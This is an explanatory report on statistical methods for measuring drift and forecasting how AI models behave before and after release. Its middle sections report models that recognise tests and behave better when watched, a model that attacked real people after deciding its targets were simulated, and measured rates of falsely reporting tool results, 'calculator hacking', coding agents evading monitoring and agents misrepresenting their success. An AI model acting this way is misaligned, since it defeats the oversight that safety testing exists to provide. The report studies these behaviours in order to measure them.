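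Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reports smaller grader errors than Messing, but for comparisons between versions of a model under one grader. The grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it marked 600 answers again. If a grader is too strict by the same amount both times, the strictness cancels out when the results are compared, so Kaplan's smaller errors apply to a claim that the share of safe answers has fallen. A claim such as "94% of this system's answers are safe" ought to hold under any reasonable grader, so Messing's larger errors apply to it. A company that keeps its grader fixed can therefore measure drift more precisely than safety itself, as long as the grader can detect the kind of change that occurs.

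### Related questions

So far each question has counted as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose instead that the phone company writes 40 questions and then rewords each of them four times to get 200. If the assistant doesn't know the refund period, it will probably get all five versions of that question wrong. Statisticians call such a group a *cluster*, and they measure the loss of information with the *design effect*:

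Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of questions per cluster, and ρ (rho) is how similar the results within a cluster are, from 0 (no more similar than results from different clusters) to 1 (identical). With *m* = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the variance is three times as large and the 200 questions give only as much precision as about 67 independent ones.

Real tests can lose more precision than this. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 points when accounting for shared passages. By that measure, the 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction raised the standard error by only 10%.

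Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from a collection that contains many variants of each problem template. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. In the second case, the ordinary 95% interval was about as wide as in the first, but it contained the true score only 51% of the time. Tasks from the same software project in SWE-bench Verified were much less alike than problems from the same template (ρ was about 0.04, compared with 0.74). Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random therefore raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

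A test with only two or three clusters gives very little information about how clusters differ, so Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results. On SWE-bench Verified, the published results of ten other systems were enough to predict the loss of precision for a typical new system to within about 3%, except when all 40 tasks came from one project. The phone company could do the same with results from its assistant's previous version. It should also treat live data as clustered, since five questions from one customer in the same conversation are not independent.

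### The same questions before and after

If the company puts the same 200 questions to the assistant again, instead of new ones, the hard questions are hard both times and most of the luck of the draw cancels out. This is a *paired* comparison. Only the questions whose mark has changed carry any information about whether accuracy has changed. Let *b* be the number that went from right to wrong and *c* the number that went from wrong to right. Then

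*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

This is a form of a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. The fall from 90% to 86% is a net loss of eight questions out of 200. If ten answers got worse and two got better, *z* is 8 / √12, or 2.3, and chance is an unlikely explanation. With separate sets of questions, the same fall gave a *z* of 1.2. But if 24 answers got worse and 16 got better, *z* is only 1.3. Those 40 changes are about as many as the company would see if the two sets of results were unrelated, so pairing gains almost nothing.

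*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) used paired tests to check whether cheaper ways of running a model had made it worse. In one case, accuracy on 20,282 questions fell by 0.29 points, with a paired standard error of 0.14 points. Treating the two scores as independent would have given a standard error of about 0.49 points, too large to detect the fall. Even with pairing, the evidence is modest, since the three tests used gave probabilities of 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6% for a fall this large by chance.

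Pairing works even better when combined with repeated answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that, once both models answer the same questions, their own randomness is usually the larger remaining source of noise. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the comparison uses neither method. Either method alone lowers this to 8 points, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4.

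Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping questions whose marks never change. They ran one model ten times on a test of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 that it always got right or always wrong. The remaining questions accounted for about 89% of the changed marks in a later comparison, at roughly half the cost. The shortened test no longer measures accuracy, though, and it would miss a new fault in something the model had always done correctly. A company might use the shortened test for frequent checks and run the full one less often.

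Pairing requires both runs to use the same questions, so it suits repeated runs of the pre-release test. It does not work for comparing results from this week's customers with last week's, because customers ask different questions each week.

### The smallest drift a test can detect

A test that finds no significant fall may simply have been too small. The *minimum detectable drift* is the smallest change that a test would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. Suppose the company raises an alarm when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true drift is *d*, the measured values scatter around *d*, and 80% of them lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% of them to set off the alarm, that point has to be at the alarm level:

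*d* − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE, so *d* = 2.8 SE

With 200 questions each time and 90% accuracy, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 3 points, and the minimum detectable drift is 8.4 points. The table gives this minimum for other numbers of questions. The last column assumes a paired comparison in which 6% of the marks change, as in the example where ten answers got worse and two got better.

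| Questions each time | New questions each time | Same questions each time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.4 points | 4.8 points |
| 500 | 5.3 points | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 3.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 2,000 | 2.7 points | 1.5 points |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 0.7 points |

The figures in the middle column are slightly too low for large falls, because scores vary more as accuracy moves towards 50%. With 200 questions, a fall from 90% would have to be closer to 10 points to be detected. An 80% chance of detection is also not a very high standard, since it means missing one in five drifts of exactly that size. For a 90% chance, Kaplan multiplies the figures by 1.16.

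To detect a drift as small as the assistant's fall from 88% to 87%, the phone company would need about 16,600 marked answers at each date instead of a few hundred.

Miller gives an example in which 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference between two models that answer the same questions. The calculation uses 1/9 for the variance of the differences, but the example's assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the number to about 727. The conclusion that a new test should have at least 1,000 questions still seems sensible, because the example assumes that the models' answers have no randomness.

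### Failures too rare to appear in the test

Suppose the company runs 1,000 test conversations and the assistant never gives away a customer's personal data. If the true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The true rate could therefore still be 0.3%, which would mean about 300 leaks a month in 100,000 real conversations.

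For other numbers of trials *n*, the upper limit is close to 3/*n*. To support a claim that failures happen less than once in 10,000 conversations, the company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Running 100 prompts 300 times each would give weaker evidence, because the trials would be clustered and the 100 prompts may not include the dangerous request.

Changes in the rate of rare failures are even harder to detect. If the true rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, a 1,000-trial test run after the change has a 14% chance of showing no failures. For an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, the company would need about 23,500 trials before the change and as many after.

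### Measuring an unchanged system twice

All these calculations rest on assumptions, and a company can check some of them with a *null test*, which measures an unchanged system twice. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Kaplan did this for 40 combinations of model and settings, using 180 questions about whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task needed. The two results typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the 5% expected by chance. If it had excluded zero in ten cases, the stated intervals would have been too narrow.

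Some variation between runs is harmless. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to a small OpenAI model at temperature zero, and the number of different answers was 24% of the number of runs. Most rewording does not change whether an answer is right. When Kübler and colleagues gave an unchanged model the same 25,282 questions again, about 330 marks (1.3%) changed. Almost as many went up as down, so accuracy moved by only 0.02 points, and counting every changed answer as drift would have raised a false alarm.

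The conditions of a null test should vary as much as those of the later comparison. Kübler and colleagues found that up to 2.8% of the marks changed when they moved the same model to other hardware or software. Kaplan's readings of an unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers. Two runs on one server on the same afternoon would not reveal this variation, and the company would mistake it for drift six months later. A null test that repeats the same questions also cannot show how much the choice of questions matters.

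When a comparison finds no drift, an *equivalence bound* gives how large a change could have gone undetected. Kaplan defines it as the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval for the difference. The interval is 90% because it combines two tests at the 5% level, one for a fall larger than the bound and one for a rise that large.

Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%, and the company decided beforehand that a three-point fall would be serious. With 200 new questions each time, the 90% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 4.5, so the equivalence bound is ±5.5 points. With 2,000 questions it is ±2.1 points. The company would report "no significant change" in either case, but only the larger test rules out a three-point fall.

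### Choosing the version with the best score

A baseline can also be too high because the developer chose to release the version that scored best. Suppose the phone company writes ten versions of the assistant's instructions, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests each on its own set of 200 questions. The standard error is 2.1 points, and the highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, or about 93.3%. The company releases the version with that score and records 93.3% as the baseline. On new questions the assistant will score about 90%, so the company will see a fall of 3.3 points even though the assistant has not changed. The effect is smaller if all ten versions answer the same questions, because an easy set of questions then raises every score.

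This is the *winner's curse*. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated its size on public leaderboards by repeatedly drawing tasks at random, re-ranking the models and measuring how much luck had helped the winner. On SWE-bench Verified, two of 173 models tied for first place at 79.2%, and the estimated correction lowers their scores by 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. Across 14 tests, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

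Xu and colleagues checked the method by choosing the winner on half of the tasks and rescoring it on the other half. The winner's original score was off by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced the error to 0.73. Deliberately searching for a good score can add more error. Messing cites Meta, which tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the best result.

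The same problem arises when a developer improves a prompt by repeatedly trying it on the test questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments with eleven models that scores from such a search can be too high, sometimes by enough to change the decision on whether the tuned version is better than the original. The paper's method fixes a shortlist of candidates, then repeatedly splits a separate set of questions, using one part to choose among the candidates and the other to measure the result.

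A simpler version would be enough for the phone company. It could use 300 of its 500 questions to choose among the ten sets of instructions, then test only the chosen set on the other 200. The baseline would have a standard error of about 2 points, larger than if it came from all 500 questions, but the selection would no longer inflate it.

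## Estimating before release how a system will behave in real use

The phone company's assistant got 92% of the test questions right but only 88% of customers' questions in the first two weeks, because customers asked a different mix of questions. A larger test with the original mix would have made the 92% estimate more precise without revealing this drop. The company could have predicted the drop by taking the assistant's test accuracy on each kind of question and weighting it by how often that kind appears in its old customer records.

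Reweighting only works for kinds of question that the test contains. Some customers will paste in a whole bill and ask why it is higher than last month's, and if the test has no questions like that, the company has no accuracy figure to weight. Safety tests often use deliberately difficult prompts, so their failure rates do not translate into rates per 100,000 ordinary conversations. A language model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

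### Models that recognise a test

Most tests are easy to tell apart from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as one or the other. In every group of conventional tests, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it misclassified came largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

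A model that can recognize a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. In 1.2% to 26.8% of runs testing whether it would scheme or cheat, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations.

Newer models show more signs of recognising tests. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, as Mowshowitz relays it, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz considers GPT-6 Astra already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without verbalising it. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of US models in a few months.

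In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published its own findings. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for the models tested earlier. A model that can do this can probably also recognise a test without writing that down, so counts of test recognition based on written reasoning are best treated as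 minimums.

A model that recognises a test can look safer than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, with tentative results, on a task that tempts agents to cheat. When a sentence was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 53% of runs instead of 57%. The measured improvement between versions was therefore 23 points without the sentence and 46 points with it. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research also described models doing more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of the test, and less when researchers added it.

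But tests can also make a system look worse than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. Telling an agent only that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially. Telling it a false purpose for the test changed the rate in the opposite direction.

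A model can also use the belief that nothing is real to justify harm. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reconstructed the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed it was in a simulation.

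Developers therefore can't apply a standard correction for test recognition, and they seldom publish what a specific correction would require. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which investigators examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2. They linked awareness of the test to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

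### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI avoid much of this problem by testing a new model on its predecessor's conversations. Their method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps.

1. *Sample.* The team picks users' messages at random from the old model's recent conversations. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest.
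2. *Regenerate.* The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. *Audit.* An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. *Freeze and forecast.* The team adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the grader's instructions for each one. The share of simulated replies with a given behaviour is the forecast of its rate in real use.
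5. *Check.* After release, the team runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compares the rates with the forecasts.

The phone company could do this with its stored chats. A customer who has just heard about a fee from the old assistant might write "but your colleague said it was free", and the new assistant would have to reply to that. Because the messages are a random sample, each kind of request appears roughly in proportion to how common it is, without any reweighting. Freezing the grader removes one source of measurement change from the comparison, and the results of step 5 can serve as an early-production baseline. The replayed conversations are also hard for the model to distinguish from real ones. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, about the same rate as for real conversations.

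The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic through OpenAI's API. The forecasts therefore don't cover a product like the phone company's assistant, which would use the API.

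Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two alternatives. One used OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The other used each behaviour's rate in the previous model as the forecast for the new one.

### How good the forecasts were

The simulation predicted well whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In 13 cases, difficult prompts were available for comparison and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). The simulation was right in all five cases where only one method was right. If the two methods were equally good, a split that one-sided would occur about 6% of the time. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts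 in 16.

Three of the six misses from the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. Every model had a failure rate of 0% on the prompts in that category, but in real use the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6. The test was saturated, so it could not have detected any of these changes.

Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This may mostly reflect the ability to tell common behaviours from rare ones. A method that overestimated every rate tenfold would have a correlation of 1. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a more useful figure, a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7.

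The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting facts as true when its own reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
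| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Calculator hacking* is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, so the prediction was off by a factor of about 21. The simulation also predicted that the rate of invented facts would fall by half, but it rose by a fifth. It did correctly predict that false reports about tools would triple, which nobody could have learned from the old rate.

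Over all 20 behaviours, the simulation was no better than assuming that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real outcome:

Loss = −[*K* × ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) × ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

Here *p* is the forecast rate and *K* is the number of cases in *N* real replies. A lower loss is better, and errors on common behaviours count most. The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher. Its lower loss on false reports about tools and its higher loss on invented facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

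The simulation was closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours that had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that had changed less. The second result is unsurprising because the old rate for those nine is by definition within a factor of 1.5 of the new one. A developer doesn't know before release which behaviours will change, so can't use the simulation only where it does better. A large forecast change is a good reason to investigate, though the forecast for calculator hacking shows that the change may come from the simulation itself.

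The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They had a slightly higher average loss than the old rates and no significant advantage over the difficult prompts. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. These were significantly better than the difficult prompts. The team then found two errors in the figures for the alternatives, and correcting them reduced the advantage (*p* = 0.047). Because the team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmation. Nine of the 13 cases behind the 92% are also retrospective, since they concern GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

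The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit found it when the team later simulated that model's release. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. If the audit notices everything that appears at least ten times, this result rules out new kinds of misbehaviour that occur more than about once in 35,000 replies. Because of the limits on detecting rare failures described earlier, the method can't detect misbehaviour below a certain rate. OpenAI puts its limit at about one case in 200,000 messages and still uses adversarial tests for rarer dangers.

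### Where the errors come from

A forecast can fail because users talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation differs from the real product. After the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues could separate the two by also simulating GPT-5.4 on its own conversations:

forecast / real rate = (simulated on old conversations / simulated on new conversations) × (simulated on new conversations / real rate)

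The first factor is the error from the change in conversations, and the second is the error from the simulated setting. These errors can cancel out. If a behaviour has a simulated rate of 20 on old conversations and 10 on new ones, and its real rate is 20, the forecast of 20 is exactly right even though each error is twofold.

The largest errors came mainly from the simulated setting. With a perfect setting, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that simulated replies were generated with different software from real traffic, a mismatch it has since corrected. A developer can check for such faults before a release with a null test, which simulates the old model on its own conversations. Any difference from the old model's real rates, beyond chance, is the simulator's error.

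Agents are harder to simulate because they edit files, search the web and send requests. An unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions, Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A further model then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra material, and 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing, when the simulator had all of it. OpenAI has since used simulated internal coding traffic for a forecast in its system card for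 GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the graders depend on the model's written reasoning. The category of invented facts, for instance, counts a case only if the reasoning indicates that the fact is untrue. If a later model writes down less of its reasoning, its rate of invented facts will appear to fall even if it misleads users just as often and the grader's instructions stay the same.

The rates also varied considerably while the same model was in use. Williams and colleagues compared week-to-week variation within a release with the change from one release to the next. The variation within a release was larger for the median behaviour, but the change between releases was larger for the most variable behaviours, those above the 75th percentile. OpenAI updated its standing instructions to the models during these periods, so changes in what users asked explain only part of the variation. Because rates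 can shift within a release, replaying the most recent conversations available seems sensible, though the study did not do this. Evaluators who compare the old model's last month with the new model's first could also easily attribute to the new model a change that was already under way.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to have their chats published. Five newer models each wrote a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, and a grader checked the replies for 19 behaviours.

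The forecasts were informative, though they were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. In Williams and colleagues' version of the experiment, which used three models, forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When tested with WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often as in real use, although nobody in 2023 could have had that behaviour in mind.

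WildChat is much less useful for estimating behaviour on agentic tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consist only of a greeting. For the six behaviours most related to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than for the others. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so the two figures are probably different kinds of average. The weakness is plausible, because a model has few chances to misreport long work in a short chat.

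Newer public data may help forecast how coding agents will behave. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public SWE-chat dataset. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in around 2%. Replaying such sessions with a new model would still require simulated tools, and someone would have to check the forecasts against real rates, as Sheahan and Carroll did for chat.

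Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for probing high-stakes misbehaviour with invented scenarios, and the two methods gave the same order for 53 of the 55 pairs. Since WildChat contains mostly everyday requests, this may mean that ordinary misbehaviour predicts the dangerous kind, or that Petri's overall score largely reflects ordinary faults, a question Sheahan and Carroll leave open.

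### Shadow running and gradual release

Replayed conversations are always slightly out of date. *Shadow running* avoids this by sending each live request to the old and new systems at the same time. The user sees only the old system's reply, and the developer stores both replies.

Suppose the phone company runs a new version this way for a week and marks both versions' replies to 1,000 questions, each from a different customer. The old version gets 88% right. The new one corrects 40 of the old one's errors but makes 20 new ones, so it gets 90% right. A paired comparison gives *z* = 20 / √60, or about 2.6, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A holiday rush or a new tariff can't explain it either, because both versions answered the same questions. If the new version scored 94% on the company's own test, the company also learns that its lab-to-field gap is about −4 points before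 any customer has relied on its answers.

However, the customer's next message is always a response to the old version. If the new assistant begins by asking which country the customer is travelling to, nobody answers, and a grader may mark the question as a failure. The company must also stop the shadow version from carrying out actions, or a customer could get the same refund twice. The company can't measure anything that depends on such actions or on a longer exchange until real customers use the new version.

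A *gradual release* limits how many customers get the new version at first. The company might give it to a random 5% and leave the rest on the old one. If the company has 100,000 conversations a month and the new version has a fault that affects 1% of them, about 50 conversations go wrong in the first month instead of 1,000. Customers on the old version are a comparison group from the same weeks, which matters if rates vary as much within a release as they did at OpenAI.

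With only 5,000 conversations a month on the new version, the company could still miss small differences in accuracy and rare failures such as leaks of personal data. Before it sees the results, the company should separately decide how large a difference should stop the release.

The choice of first users also affects how well early results represent later use. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. This limits early harm, but the first organisations may use the model for quite different work from later users, which would make their results a poor baseline for everyone. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues measured rates in real use from 7 to 21 days after release, leaving out the first week.

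The phone company could similarly treat the results from the first 5% as provisional and take its early-production baseline once most customers have the new version. Keeping a random 5% on the old version for a few more months would also help it interpret later changes. If results fell for both versions, that would suggest that customers' questions or the correct answers had changed, whereas a fall only in the new version's results would suggest a cause in that version.

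## Statistical methods for comparing live data with the baseline

Once the phone company's assistant is in use, the company has every question as soon as a customer types it, but it learns the correct answers to only some of them, often weeks later. Some methods therefore compare today's inputs with earlier inputs, and others compare today's error rate with an earlier one. Either way, the company first has to decide which earlier data count as normal.

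### The reference data and the live window

These earlier data are the *reference data*. They can come from training, from validation (the cases set aside to test the system before release) or from early production. Training data are a poor baseline for accuracy because the model has already learned from them and usually makes fewer errors on them than on other data. They can still be used to compare inputs, unless the developer filtered them heavily. AWS's *MLOPS01-BP03 Monitor model adherence to business requirements*, a guide for users of Amazon's cloud services, recommends building the baseline from the validation dataset and basing alert thresholds on that baseline.

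That advice works well if the validation data resemble real use. In the phone company's case they did not, because customers asked about charges abroad far more often than the test did. The population stability index, a common measure of change in inputs that the next part explains, gives these results (the share of questions about charges abroad is in brackets):

| Reference data | Live data | Index | Usual reading |
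|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions (15%) | First two weeks (35%) | 0.22 | Investigate |
| Test questions (15%) | Six months later (40%) | 0.33 | Large change |
| First two weeks (35%) | Six months later (40%) | 0.01 | No change |

If the company uses the test questions as its reference, it gets a warning every day from the first, and its staff will probably learn to ignore the warnings. If it uses the first two weeks of live data, it gets no warning and never finds out that the test was unrepresentative. It could avoid both problems by comparing the first two weeks with the test once, to measure the lab-to-field gap, and comparing all later data with the first two weeks.

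The reference can also move. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a course chapter hosted by the EU, lists fixed, sliding and growing reference windows, and references built from a model of the earlier data. A sliding window, such as "the previous month", adapts to harmless long-term changes but can miss slow drift, as can comparing each release only with the last one. Suppose the share of questions about charges abroad rises by one point a month, from 35% to 47% over a year, and the company samples 1,000 questions each month. Each monthly rise is about half a standard error, so a comparison with the previous month will rarely detect it. A comparison of the last month with the first shows a rise of 12 points, or 5.5 standard errors.

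The length of the live window matters for a similar reason. If the assistant's error rate jumped from 12% to 18% a week ago, the average over the last 30 days has risen by only 1.4 points. A one-day window would show the full six-point jump, but with much more noise. Windows of whole weeks are usually safer than windows of ten days, since people may ask different questions at weekends.

### Measuring a change in the inputs

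The *population stability index* (PSI) comes from banking, where lenders use it to check whether today's applicants resemble the people on whose records they built a credit model. The lender sorts applicants into bins, for example by credit score, and compares the share in each bin with the baseline share:

PSI = Σ (live share − baseline share) × ln(live share / baseline share)

Suppose the lender chose four bins that each held 25% of applicants at the start, and they now hold 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

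| Bin | Baseline share | Live share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 25% | 10% | −0.15 × ln 0.4 = 0.137 |
| Second | 25% | 20% | −0.05 × ln 0.8 = 0.011 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 0.05 × ln 1.2 = 0.009 |
| Highest scores | 25% | 40% | 0.15 × ln 1.6 = 0.070 |
| Total | | | 0.228 |

By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean the model needs rebuilding. This lender's 0.23 is just below the highest category. The index would also be 0.23 if the shares were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, with applicants becoming riskier instead of safer, because it measures the size of a change, not its direction.

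*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the cut-offs to an example that Lewis gave in 1994. Lewis did not tie them to any particular size of shift or to sampling noise. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) points out that people use them without reference to how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

Both depend heavily on the number of cases. When nothing has changed, the index averages roughly (*B* − 1) / *n* for *B* bins and *n* live cases, so a lender with ten bins and 50 borrowers should expect about 0.18 from chance alone. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated this situation, the index reached 0.25 in 24% of runs. They also simulated a real shift with ten bins and a true index of 0.1, and the measured index reached 0.25 in 55% of runs with 50 borrowers and in 0.03% of runs with 500. The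 same shift would therefore lead most small lenders to rebuild their models but almost no large ones, whose measured index would correctly be close to 0.1.

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* does take sample size into account. It measures the largest gap between the baseline and live cumulative shares, meaning the shares of cases at or below each value. In the lender's example, the cumulative shares were 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% and are now 10%, 30%, 60% and 100%, so the largest gap is 20 points. With 100 live cases and a very large baseline, a gap of more than about 14 points is significant at the 5% level. The test needs values with a natural order, so it suits credit scores better than question topics. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* recommends the related Anderson–Darling test when changes in rare, extreme values matter most.

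Both measures cover one variable at a time and can miss a change in how variables combine. Suppose half of the phone company's customers are businesses and half of all questions concern charges abroad. At first, businesses and private customers ask about charges abroad equally often. Later, only businesses do. Both shares are still 50%, so neither variable's distribution has changed, even though each group's questions have changed considerably.

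A *kernel test* can detect this. The analyst chooses a kernel, a formula for how similar two cases are, and calculates the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the baseline + average similarity within the live data − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both sets come from the same source, a live case is about as similar to a baseline case as to another live case, and the result is close to zero. To see how large a value chance could produce, the analyst shuffles the labels "baseline" and "live" many times and recalculates. The method also works on text once another model has turned each text into a list of numbers. However, a badly chosen kernel, the function that measures similarity, may treat the cases that differ as similar.

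In a *classifier test*, the analyst trains a second model to predict whether a case comes from the baseline or the live data, then tests it on held-out cases. If the two sets are the same size and nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time. On 1,000 held-out cases the standard error is 1.6 points, so a score of 56% is strong evidence of a change. The analyst can then check which variables the classifier relied on, and this is often more useful than the score.

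### Harmless shifts and invisible ones

With enough data, any of the significance tests will detect changes too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose clients were 50% male when it built its model and are now 50.5% male. With 100,000 clients in each sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test puts the probability of a difference this large arising by chance at 0.15%, which would normally count as strong evidence that the population has changed. With 1,000 clients in each sample, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

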